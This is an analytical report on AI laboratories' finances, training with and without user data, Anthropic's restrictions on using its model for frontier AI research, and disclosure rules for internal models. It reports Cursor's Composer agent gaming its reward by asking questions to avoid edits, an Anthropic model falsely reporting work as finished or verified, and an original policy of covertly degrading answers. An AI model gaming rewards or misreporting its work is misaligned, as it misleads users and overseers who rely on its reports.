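### If Anthropic stopped serving customers

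The accounts make it possible to estimate how long Anthropic could last in the strong version of decoupling, with no customers at all. Suppose it moves every chip that serves customers to research, keeps all its staff and drops every other expense. It starts with the $131 billion it had before the listing and raises no more money.

At the third-quarter rate, compute costs $39.6 billion a year. Dina gives staff costs of $1.7 billion for the quarter, of which $1.1 billion was paid in shares, so wages in cash come to about $2.4 billion a year. How long the money lasts then depends on how fast the compute bill grows:

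| Growth in the compute bill | Compute bill in the first year | How long $131 billion lasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40 billion | 3.1 years |
| Doubles every year | $79 billion | 1.3 years |
| Quadruples every year | $158 billion | About 10 months |

The three-year figure assumes that Anthropic's bill stays flat, but the company has already committed to spending too much for that. Forlini reports deals for up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029, and $125.2 billion of rent over five years for data centres that partners will run for Anthropic. If Anthropic uses all of this, the two items alone will come to more than $55 billion a year. Epoch AI has reported fourfold growth in Anthropic's compute spending, so the last row shows roughly what it would take to continue at that rate.

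In return, research would gain all the chips that now serve customers. Based on the first-half split, this would raise research compute by about 37%. Under Tadepalli's formula, in which compute has an exponent of 0.45, that increase would speed up software progress by only about 15%. If agents did all the research, as in the earlier worked example, software progress would speed up by the full 37%.

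Either gain would happen only once. A laboratory whose compute grows fourfold every year gets 37% more in less than three months. Anthropic would be giving up nearly $70 billion a year in revenue for an increase it could get by waiting that long, provided its customers kept paying for the growth.

The case for giving up customers seems stronger for a laboratory that expects a very fast takeoff. If its agents could do all the research and three months decided who won, going without customers for a year might be worth it. Anthropic's agents can't do all the research yet, although Rijo quotes a warning in the amendment that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

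### Borrowing against future customers

A laboratory can get chips before it has earned the money to pay for them. In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan to build computing infrastructure in the United States. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Investors arranged much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

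About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in systems that need more than a gigawatt of power. A separate company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders, who can claim the equipment if Anthropic stops paying.

Broadcom, which supplies the systems, promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic defaults. The debt has three layers, and its promise covers only two of them:

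| Layer of debt | Amount | Interest rate | Covered by Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government debt | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Lenders in the B layer, who are repaid last, accepted the risk that Anthropic would fail and charged 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. On $24 billion, that difference comes to $660 million a year. Epoch AI notes that some of the difference reflects the A2 lenders being repaid sooner, so Broadcom's promise is worth somewhat less than $660 million a year.

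The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centres. Separate project companies borrow to build them, the data-centre company Fluidstack rents the finished buildings, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack to use them. Google promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. Lenders still wanted 7.75% interest at one site, Lake Mariner in New York, where they also face the risk that construction will run late.

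Anthropic got chips and buildings worth more than five times its yearly sales before those sales could pay for them. This is the best evidence in its finances that revenue matters less than the flywheel implies. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the first limit on compute growth at the leading laboratories.

But the lenders were still relying on Anthropic's future customers. Broadcom and Google pay only if someone defaults, and Broadcom's guarantee is reportedly limited to $29 billion. Otherwise, all the money comes from Anthropic. Repaying $34.5 billion over five years would take about $7 billion a year before interest, which is most of what Anthropic's customers were paying it when it announced the plan, so the lenders must have expected sales to grow a great deal.

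Both guarantors had a reason to take part because they make money when laboratories use more TPUs. Suppliers that guarantee a laboratory's debts may also gain some power over it. The arrangement has continued to grow. Dina describes another lease, announced in October, under which Broadcom will absorb losses on $63 billion of chips if Anthropic defaults.

A laboratory that planned to build the best model, keep it private and sell nothing would find it harder to borrow. It could offer its chips as security, but used chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, and a guarantor would want to know how the laboratory would pay the rent.

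### The November listing

Shareholders can wait longer than lenders because a company has no deadline for repaying them. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 per new share, above the $70 to $78 it had suggested to investors. The initial sale of $81.3 billion was the largest stock market listing ever, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion in June.

Two days later Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks handling the sale had also used their option to buy more shares, bringing the total to 1.127 billion. overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026) gives the proceeds as $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders the rest. A private sale at the same price raised another $26.0 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), the price valued the company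 at about $1.5 trillion, less than the $2 trillion expected earlier.

Anthropic's own share of the money was about $117.6 billion before fees, enough for nearly three years of compute at the third-quarter rate. Together with the earlier $131 billion, it would now last a laboratory without customers almost six years if the compute bill stayed flat, two years if the bill doubled every year, and about fourteen months if it quadrupled every year.

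Anthropic could probably afford to drop its customers for a year or more and keep expanding its research, which very few companies have ever been able to do. It might not be wise, though, because the listing covers only about 13% of the $895 billion, and the company would have to find the rest without any sales.

Public shareholders would have little say in whether Anthropic puts research ahead of revenue. The registration statement gives the founders a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so other shareholders couldn't outvote them. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the board. Shareholders could still sell their shares, and then Anthropic would raise less the next time it needed money for chips.

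## Cursor and DeepSeek-R1: training with and without users' data

Customers can supply training data as well as money. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published a detailed account of training one of its models on whether programmers accept the model's suggestions. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek has published a detailed account of training R1-Zero without such data. That model improved at mathematics and code by attempting problems whose answers a program could check.

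### Training on the Tab key

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next change to the code. If the model is confident enough, a suggestion appears, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it. In September 2025 Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described how Cursor trains the model on these choices. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The loop has four steps:

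1. Cursor sends the current version of the model to its users.
2. The model makes suggestions, and Cursor records which ones programmers accept.
3. Cursor turns each result into a reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0.
4. Cursor adjusts the model towards higher rewards and sends out the new version.

If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which simplifies to p − 0.25. The model therefore maximizes its reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

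Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and each pass through the loop took one and a half to two hours, or roughly 25 to 33 million requests, although the model shows nothing in response to many of them. Speed matters because the method relies on reactions to the current version of the model, and reactions to an old version are a poor guide to how people would respond to the new one. A laboratory that lost its users would therefore soon lose most of the benefit, even if it kept all its records.

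The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions per request as before. Nearly all the measured gain came from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected. Users are the obvious source of data on when a model should not make a suggestion, but these figures don't show that training on their data improved the code it writes.

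### What users add to a coding agent

By March 2026 Cursor was using a similar loop for Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor turns billions of tokens of users' interactions into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. In a test on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These gains are small, but a loop that runs several times a day could accumulate them.

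Simulated coding environments are still the main way to train such models. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an openly released model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. It trained the model further on code and then in simulations of real Cursor sessions. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the next version was trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program and Composer has to rebuild it. The program's existing tests check the result, so no user has to judge it.

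Jackson and colleagues write that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and that cheating is harder to get away with when real people depend on a model's work. Their examples only partly support this. Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no points for code it hadn't written. Users' reactions weren't enough to stop this, so Cursor's staff had to change the reward after the company's monitoring caught the problem.

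Cursor then made more use of its users' data. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July 2026, describes a model that Cursor trained jointly with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, using "trillions of tokens of Cursor data". The data included records of programmers working with agents. DeepSeek trained its latest models on 32 to 33 trillion tokens, so if Grok 4.5 was trained on a similar amount, Cursor's data was a substantial part of the total.

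This hasn't put Grok ahead of its main rivals. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI itself did not claim that Grok 4.5 outperformed the largest and latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* is accompanied by scores on CursorBench, a test built from work done in Cursor, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gets 51.8% and Grok 4.7 gets 46.3%. Having Cursor's data therefore wasn't enough to win even on Cursor's test, but the comparison doesn't show that user data is useless, because Anthropic has many programmers among its own customers.

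Cursor also needed chips. When SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August, Cursor (2026) said its models would benefit from access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world". The all-stock deal valued Cursor at $60 billion, according to *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026). Cursor brought in $608 million of revenue in its first seven weeks under SpaceX, or about $4.6 billion a year, so SpaceX paid about 13 times annual sales. It might have paid that for the business alone, so the price doesn't show how much the user data was worth.

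Cursor could also lose its supply of user data. SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November, and Ehsan points out that many developers had chosen Cursor because it seemed neutral between AI companies. The editor still offers other companies' models, but OpenAI reportedly planned to withdraw its own in November, then granted an extension.

### Training on answers a program can check

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek instead took a model trained on web pages and books and gave it problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. The model attempted each problem 16 times, and a program compared each final answer with the known solution or ran the code against a set of tests. DeepSeek rewarded only correct results and the required format, without showing the model how to reason.

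The training compares the model's attempts at the same problem. Leaving format aside, a correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. DeepSeek subtracts the average of the 16 scores from each score and divides by their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. If 4 of the 16 are right, each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and the training makes the reasoning in the correct attempts more likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, there is no difference to learn from. A laboratory that trains this way therefore needs a steady supply of problems that its model can solve only some of the time.

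R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor's score. In programming contests, the trained model outperformed about 80% of human participants.

The whole run involved about 5.3 million attempts. Cursor Tab handled that many requests in about twenty minutes. The comparison is loose, since each of R1-Zero's attempts could run to tens of thousands of tokens and take far more computation. But DeepSeek could generate all of them with compute. It concluded that the keys to better reasoning were "hard reasoning questions, a reliable verifier, and sufficient computational resources". A laboratory can have all three without customers.

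R1-Zero still depended a good deal on outsiders' work. People had written the examinations, contest problems and bug reports it was trained on, and some of the web pages used to train its base model contained answers from OpenAI's models. The finished R1, which DeepSeek trained further to be readable and helpful, also used some prompts from users who had agreed to share them. Those users mainly supplied questions, since an earlier DeepSeek model judged the answers.

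The R1 training left out mathematical proofs because they were hard to check. DeepSeek now tests its models on proofs that the proof checker Lean can verify (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Cursor similarly turns ordinary software into programming problems with checkable answers by deleting features.

### The laboratory as its own user

Much of AI research resembles the tasks R1-Zero was trained on, because an experiment produces a number, such as an error rate or a program's running time, that an agent can try to improve. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* lists optimising kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip, among the tasks the model was trained on. A computer can check that a kernel gives the right answer and measure its speed. A faster kernel makes the next model cheaper to train, and no customer is involved at any step.

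But checking an experiment can cost much more than checking a sum. If research agents needed as many attempts as R1-Zero, 5.3 million, and each attempt used one chip for an hour at $2, the total would be about $11 million. If each attempt used a thousand chip-hours, the total would be about $11 billion, more than Anthropic's whole compute bill for the first half of 2026. So agents can learn small-scale research by trial and error, but they would have to learn from far fewer attempts at large experiments, where a shortage of chips matters much more than a shortage of users.

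A laboratory can also learn from its own staff. Cursor builds CursorBench from its engineers' real sessions, because public tests are often poor guides to how useful a model will be. A typical CursorBench task has a 390-character description and requires changes to 181 lines of code. Tasks in two widely used public tests have descriptions three to eight times as long and require changes to only 7 to 10 lines. The engineers provide the vague requests and awkward problems that a company would otherwise get from customers.

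Each model can help train the next. For Grok 4.5, engineers specified problems and how to verify the solutions, and large groups of agents built the practice environments. Cursor estimates that some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. Grok 4.5 rewrote the worked examples for Grok 4.6, and AI models ran further checks to remove the bad ones.

This is direct evidence that a laboratory's agents can produce training material for their successors. The amount of new information in that material depends on how it is checked. If a program passes its tests, the next model can learn from something the last one discovered. If the only check is a rating from another model, the two models may share the same mistakes.

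A company that is its own user also has to work harder to keep its training data separate from its tests, because both come from the same place. Some of Cursor's own code got into Grok 4.5's training by accident, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor couldn't tell how large the advantage was, left the score out of the announcement and removed the code from later training.

### Medicine, law and long projects

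If training on problems with checkable answers made models equally good at everything else, a laboratory would lose little by having no users. DeepSeek's scores for R1 at successive stages of training provide a rough test of whether it does. The AlpacaEval and ArenaHard benchmarks use an AI judge to compare answers to general requests, as a substitute for human preferences.

| Stage of R1's training | AIME | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
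|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice on reasoning problems | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| After that practice | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| After adding more worked examples, including writing | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| After training for helpfulness as well as reasoning | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

In the middle stage of training, reasoning practice raised the model's AIME score by 15 points, but its AlpacaEval score rose only about 6 points and its ArenaHard score fell about 4. The large gains in general answers came later, when DeepSeek trained for them directly. Some of those gains may not be real, because DeepSeek's reward came from an AI judge using the same style of instructions as ArenaHard. The middle-stage results still suggest that the skills R1 learned from mathematics and code carried over rather weakly to general answers.

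More recent models give a similar picture, though a less controlled one. These percentages come from the Grok 4.7 announcement:

| Test | Grok 4.7 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 71.0 | 72.7 | 70.0 |
| Legal work (Harvey) | 19.6 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| Clinical reasoning (HealthBench Professional) | 56.7 | 60.5 | 62.1 |

The three models are almost equal at software engineering, but Grok's legal score is nearly eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's, so something besides coding ability must explain the gap. Grok's training on office and professional work may be the reason, but Cursor also chose which tests to publish. Grok 4.7 improved on Grok 4.6 in all three areas, as it would if skills carried over from one area to another. But it also had a larger base model and longer training on a broad mix of tasks, so the improvement doesn't show whether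 they did.

DeepSeek's current method also suggests that transfer between subjects is limited. DeepSeek trains separate specialist models in different subjects, then teaches a single model to imitate more than ten of them. This may be partly for convenience, but DeepSeek would have less reason to do it if training in mathematics were enough.

Laboratories are trying to make up for the missing checks with rubrics, which are lists of what a good answer should contain. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), an AI judge scores a research report from 0 to 4 on each item, and the weighted average makes up half of the reward. DeepSeek-V4 judges its own answers. DeepSeek jointly trains the model to write and grade answers, and reports needing only a small set of human judgements.

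Human judgement still seems to help in training. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) compares several ways of training a model to write research reports. Rubrics from a generator trained on human preferences worked better than either GPT-5's rubrics or general rubrics written by people. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that models can write rubrics for themselves, but a first round of this improved reasoning while making performance as an agent worse.

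A laboratory can get human judgement without customers, though. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain note that most other developers use fixed datasets or paid labellers. A laboratory with enough money could pay doctors to mark diagnoses and lawyers to mark contracts, so funding can replace some of the need for users.

Data on outcomes is much harder to buy. A doctor can mark a treatment plan as sensible, but only what happens to the patient shows whether it worked, and a contract's flaws may not appear until someone goes to court over it. Companies that sell to hospitals and law firms might eventually learn these outcomes, if their customers agree to share them.

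They would learn them slowly. Tab gets feedback as soon as the programmer reacts, and Composer usually gets it within an hour. As agents take on longer jobs, Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but clearer, because users will be judging finished work. For a lawsuit or a year-long project, a laboratory could go through several generations of models before a single result arrived. That delay limits how quickly even a laboratory with customers can learn from them. A laboratory that concentrated on AI research first would be betting that its later models could learn medicine or law from far fewer cases.

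## Claude Fable 5: keeping research ability inside the laboratory

A laboratory could sell its model's help with medicine and law while keeping its help with AI research to itself. Anthropic did something like this on 9 June 2026, when it released one new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with extra limits. Most of these limits concern cyberattacks and biology, but one covers frontier model development, the work of building a rival to Claude. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain goes further and holds back whole models.

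### From hidden limits to visible ones

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives three examples of the restricted work: building the pipelines for a model's first long training run, building the systems that spread training over many machines, and designing AI chips. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) reproduces the original policy, under which Fable would still answer such requests, but less well and without warning users. Anthropic could weaken the answers by altering the user's prompt, pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or retraining a small part of the model.

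Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those organisations could still see a large share of their requests affected: about 30% if they send an average amount of traffic, or about 3% if they are heavy users who together send 1% of all traffic.

AI researchers objected within hours, and the next day Anthropic agreed to make the limits visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said (Goldman, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic explained that visible limits take longer to build because users can probe them for weaknesses. It said hidden limits can be narrower, so it could release the model sooner with few false alarms (Willison, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, 2026).

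Flagged requests now go openly to a weaker model, which at first was Claude Opus 4.8. Developers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback.

Anthropic kept the restriction itself and has since extended it to Fable 5.1 and 5.2, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Opus 5 answers the flagged requests. Opus 5.5 has a similar limit, but Opus 5 has none, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Rivals can therefore get more help than in June, but still not from Anthropic's best models.

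### Safety or a protected lead

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic lets itself use the top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who try. As a result, he argued, the frontier still advances and the imbalance of power grows. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Some critics objected only to this part of the release. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he found the cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating, but he accepted that they were consistent with Anthropic's views.

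Anthropic gave two safety reasons for the limits. It worries about speeding up AI development as a whole, though it is unsure how serious that risk is, and about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. It also sees the limits as some protection against a misaligned Claude undermining research at another laboratory, where Anthropic can't monitor the model as closely as it can internally.

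Worry about the overall pace doesn't explain why Anthropic's own researchers have no such limit. Worry about rivals' safeguards does explain it, but then a laboratory with good safeguards should be able to apply for access. Anthropic has programmes of this kind for the other two restricted subjects. The table draws on its help pages and on Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers:

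| Restricted work | Anthropic's stated reason for refusing | Can vetted users apply for fewer limits? |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | It could enable cyber harm | Yes, on some models |
| Biology | It could enable biological harm | Yes |
| Frontier model development | It could help develop competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict | No programme listed |

The third row looks commercial. The system card's name for the first version, "competitive use safeguards", is weak evidence of this, because Anthropic's terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, and a company enforcing that ban would probably use the same language. The lack of a vetting programme is better evidence, because even if Anthropic can't reliably judge another laboratory's safeguards, it could still admit universities and safety organisations that will never train a frontier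 model.

A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) proposed the reverse policy. The laboratory with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could do so. The critic claimed that "by definition" the frontier would then stop moving, but the leader could still make progress with its older models, and a rival using the best model could overtake it. The rule would then apply to the new leader, and the laboratories could keep taking turns in the lead. The policy would narrow the gap between laboratories, but it would also help developers with poor safeguards, so Anthropic could reject it for honest reasons.

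A fairer test would be whether Anthropic would limit its own research if its rivals did the same. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes the company as saying that slowing the technology down would likely be good if it could be done effectively. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead might also accept a limit that froze everyone in place, so an offer to let others catch up would be the strongest evidence of a concern for safety. Anthropic could also sincerely believe that the world is safer while it leads. In that case, concern for safety and a desire to protect its lead would almost always result in the same policy, and outsiders could learn very little from its behaviour about which motive mattered more.

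Secrecy is another possible motive. If Anthropic trained Fable on its internal documents, the model might reveal research methods that cost a great deal to discover.

### What rivals lose

Whatever the motive, the restriction costs Anthropic very little. If each request brings in the same revenue, it affects 0.03% of second-quarter sales, or about $3.5 million, and the company still earns something when a weaker model answers. Selling general ability while keeping research ability is much cheaper than withholding the whole model. It also avoids the main problem with strong decoupling, because customers continue to pay for the chips.

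The benefit may also be small. In one of Anthropic's tests, the AI has to speed up a small language model's training. Mythos 5 made it about 70 times faster, Opus 4.8 33 times, and Opus 4.7, which was already on sale, 51 times. Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 because it tended to stop after one round of improvements. In a test of speeding up the low-level code that runs on chips, Mythos 5 beat Opus 4.7 by only 16%. The gap was much wider on the hardest tasks in FrontierCode, a test of software engineering, where Fable scored 29% and Opus 4.8 scored 13%.

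Anthropic also didn't think its best model was close to replacing researchers. In June it judged that AI was helping mainly with engineering and was well short of doubling the company's pace of progress. METR later estimated that AI had raised that pace by roughly 60%, which is consistent with Anthropic's judgment. A rival without access to Fable was therefore missing a useful engineering assistant that still made mistakes. In a sample of 886 internal uses, Anthropic found 41 cases where the model stated an unchecked guess as fact and 16 where it wrongly reported that work was finished or verified.

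The limits matter least to Anthropic's closest competitors. OpenAI, for example, has its own agents, which already do much of its research. A laboratory that needs Claude for this work probably has a weaker model, so the limits mostly protect Anthropic from companies further behind. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* suggests that Anthropic was thinking especially of rivals in China. The restricted tasks currently include writing low-level code for "certain non-standard chips". Anthropic doesn't name the chips, but the restriction would fit that reading if they are Chinese.

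Even a follower that trains frontier models can use Fable for much of its work. Anthropic says the filters don't affect most AI development and research. If that is true, the follower can still get help with data analysis, ordinary programming and small experiments. A broader filter would protect the lead better but turn away many more paying customers.

### Models that stay inside

Withholding a model altogether denies rivals much more. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Its researchers therefore had a model that was better at mathematics than any the public had, though a model that is good at olympiad problems isn't necessarily much better at AI research.

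Anthropic first described Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, in its *System Card* of 7 April 2026. The company considered the model too dangerous for general release and gave access only to partners. It released Fable 5, which is modestly more capable, to the public 63 days later. Anthropic must have had Mythos Preview before the April announcement, so the public was more than two months behind its staff.

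A government review can add to a laboratory's head start if its staff can keep using a model while the public can't. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* reports that Fable returned on 1 July after US officials had spent two weeks analysing and approving it.

Anthropic also has an unreleased model, "Model 2", which it disclosed in August and which is more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that the company had no plans to release it.

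Model 2 may not have stayed ahead for long. On 1 September, 18 days after the news of Model 2, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The *System Card* for the 5.1 models (2026) describes them as two forms of the company's "latest and most capable" model. If that comparison includes Model 2, the public soon got a model at least as good, apart from the restricted uses. But the comparison may cover only released models, in which case Anthropic may still have had a better one.

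### How a lead leaks out

Researchers who change laboratories take their knowledge with them. Behnam Neyshabur, one of Anthropic's critics in June, had co-led its effort to build an AI scientist. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had joined Anthropic the month before. Such researchers can tell a new employer which approaches worked, but the employer still needs time and chips to repeat them. Someone who left six months ago may also know little about their former laboratory's latest model.

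Publication spreads ideas more widely. DeepSeek's account of R1 gave every other laboratory a detailed recipe for teaching a model to reason. The leaders publish less about automated research. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully open about its measures of AI's effect on its own work "for competitive reasons". Even so, rivals can learn from a good score on a public test that something is possible and worth devoting chips to.

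The model itself could be stolen. Anthropic wrote that a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of getting access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. It doesn't think states are making this a priority. Stealing the weights would also give the thief Mythos 5's research ability. Keeping a model off the market does little to prevent theft, and a model that does most of a laboratory's research would be a more attractive target.

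Of the ways a follower can catch up, withholding a model best blocks distillation, which means training on a rival's output. Fable's filters block attempts to make it write out its private reasoning, and no weaker model answers instead. A follower can still train on Fable's ordinary answers. It can learn from a model that stays inside Anthropic only indirectly, by training on a later commercial model that the internal one helped improve.

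Together, these routes have kept followers fairly close. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. The estimate compares released models, so it leaves out the time a closed model is kept inside its laboratory before release. An open model that matched Fable 5 four months after Fable 5's release would arrive at least six months after Mythos Preview was first announced. Developers may also tune their models to popular tests, in which case an open model could be further behind in research ability than in test scores.

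Closed rivals caught up quickly as well, at least in programming. In June Mythos 5 scored 80% on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, against 59% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In the results Cursor published for Grok 4.7 that autumn, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok and Fable 5.1 were within three points of one another on a different software engineering test, with Fable last. Scores on different tests aren't directly comparable, but Anthropic's large lead in coding seems to have lasted less than six months. The limits on Fable didn't prevent this, and there was little reason to expect them to, since OpenAI and SpaceX could use their own models.

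### Four months at a faster pace

A four-month delay matters more when the leader is moving faster, and it matters most if the follower can't get the same research tools. Suppose a leader is four months ahead when its agents raise its rate of progress and keep it at the new level. In one case, the follower gets equally good agents four months later. In the other, it continues at the old pace. The table, which is this reference's own calculation, shows the gap after one year, measured in months of progress at the old pace:

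| Leader's new pace | Follower gets the same agents four months later | Follower never gets them |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 months | 4 months |
| 1.9 times as fast | 7.6 months | 14.8 months |
| 3 times as fast | 12 months | 28 months |

The middle row uses METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic has been improving its models. If the follower gets the same agents, the gap in capability nearly doubles and then stays there. If it never gets them, the gap is almost four times as large after a year and continues to grow. If r were above 1, progress would keep speeding up and both gaps would be larger.

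Keeping research ability inside the laboratory therefore helps the leader most when outsiders cannot get it elsewhere. So far they have had several other sources. OpenAI and Google build their own agents, open models follow a few months later, and Anthropic lets Opus 5 help with frontier development. The right-hand column would start to look realistic if all the leading laboratories kept their best research models private and open developers had nothing comparable to learn from or use.

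A follower in that position would probably find other ways to improve, so 14.8 months is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

### What a laboratory must disclose

Outsiders can see such a gap only if laboratories report what they use internally, and the law requires fairly little reporting of this kind. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper examined the American and European rules of 2025. They found that unclear definitions can leave internal systems outside the rules, that one-time checks miss later changes to a system, and that regulators know much less than the companies do.

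California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) goes furthest. Since January 2026 it has required large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of how they assess the internal risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries aren't released to the public, and a developer has to publish a report on a particular model only when it makes that model available to outsiders.

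The EU's AI Act mainly covers models that a company places on the European market, so it may not cover one that a laboratory uses only for its own research. According to Anthropic, New York's RAISE Act and the Californian and European rules all require developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophes. A laboratory needn't disclose in these plans how much its agents speed up its research, or how many months its staff have had a model that nobody else can use.

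Much of what the public knows about internal models therefore comes from voluntary reports. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) credits Anthropic with revealing a lot in August that it didn't have to. Such reports can still leave important questions open. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion in the February edition that the risk was very low, even though METR's reviewers had seen some unpublished material.

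In June Anthropic (2026) proposed that the law require a system card with each major release and a risk report at least every six months. This would provide more regular information about internal models, but a laboratory could start using a new one the day after a report and not have to publish the next for almost six months. Between Anthropic's February and August 2026 reports, the share of its research that Claude led rose from less than 1% to about a quarter.

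## Safe Superintelligence and Core Automation: laboratories without a product

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) keeps everything it makes inside the laboratory. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, a colleague there, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple (Fortune, 2024). By 26 November 2026 it had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration, according to FutureSearch's *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026). Core Automation, a younger and much smaller company, plans to automate its own research before it sells anything.

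Both companies are trying to do AI research without customers, as in the strong version of decoupling, but they are an imperfect test of it because neither started with a leading model.

### SSI's one product

The website of Safe Superintelligence promises "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The company says it will avoid the distraction of product cycles, and that its business model leaves its work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". In place of customers it has had three known rounds of funding:

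| Date | Amount | Valuation | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, DST Global and others |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Greenoaks, Alphabet, Nvidia and others |
| July 2026 | $5 billion | Not disclosed | Nvidia |

The $5 billion figure for Nvidia's investment comes from a person briefed on the deal, cited in Seetharaman's *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says* (2026). The companies described the amount only as substantial. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) adds up the funding rounds to get a total of about $8 billion. The Chinese technology site 智东西, in *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), cites the data firm PitchBook for $7 billion before Nvidia's investment, which would bring the total to $12 billion. The $8 billion total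 is safer because news organisations reported each of the rounds behind it.

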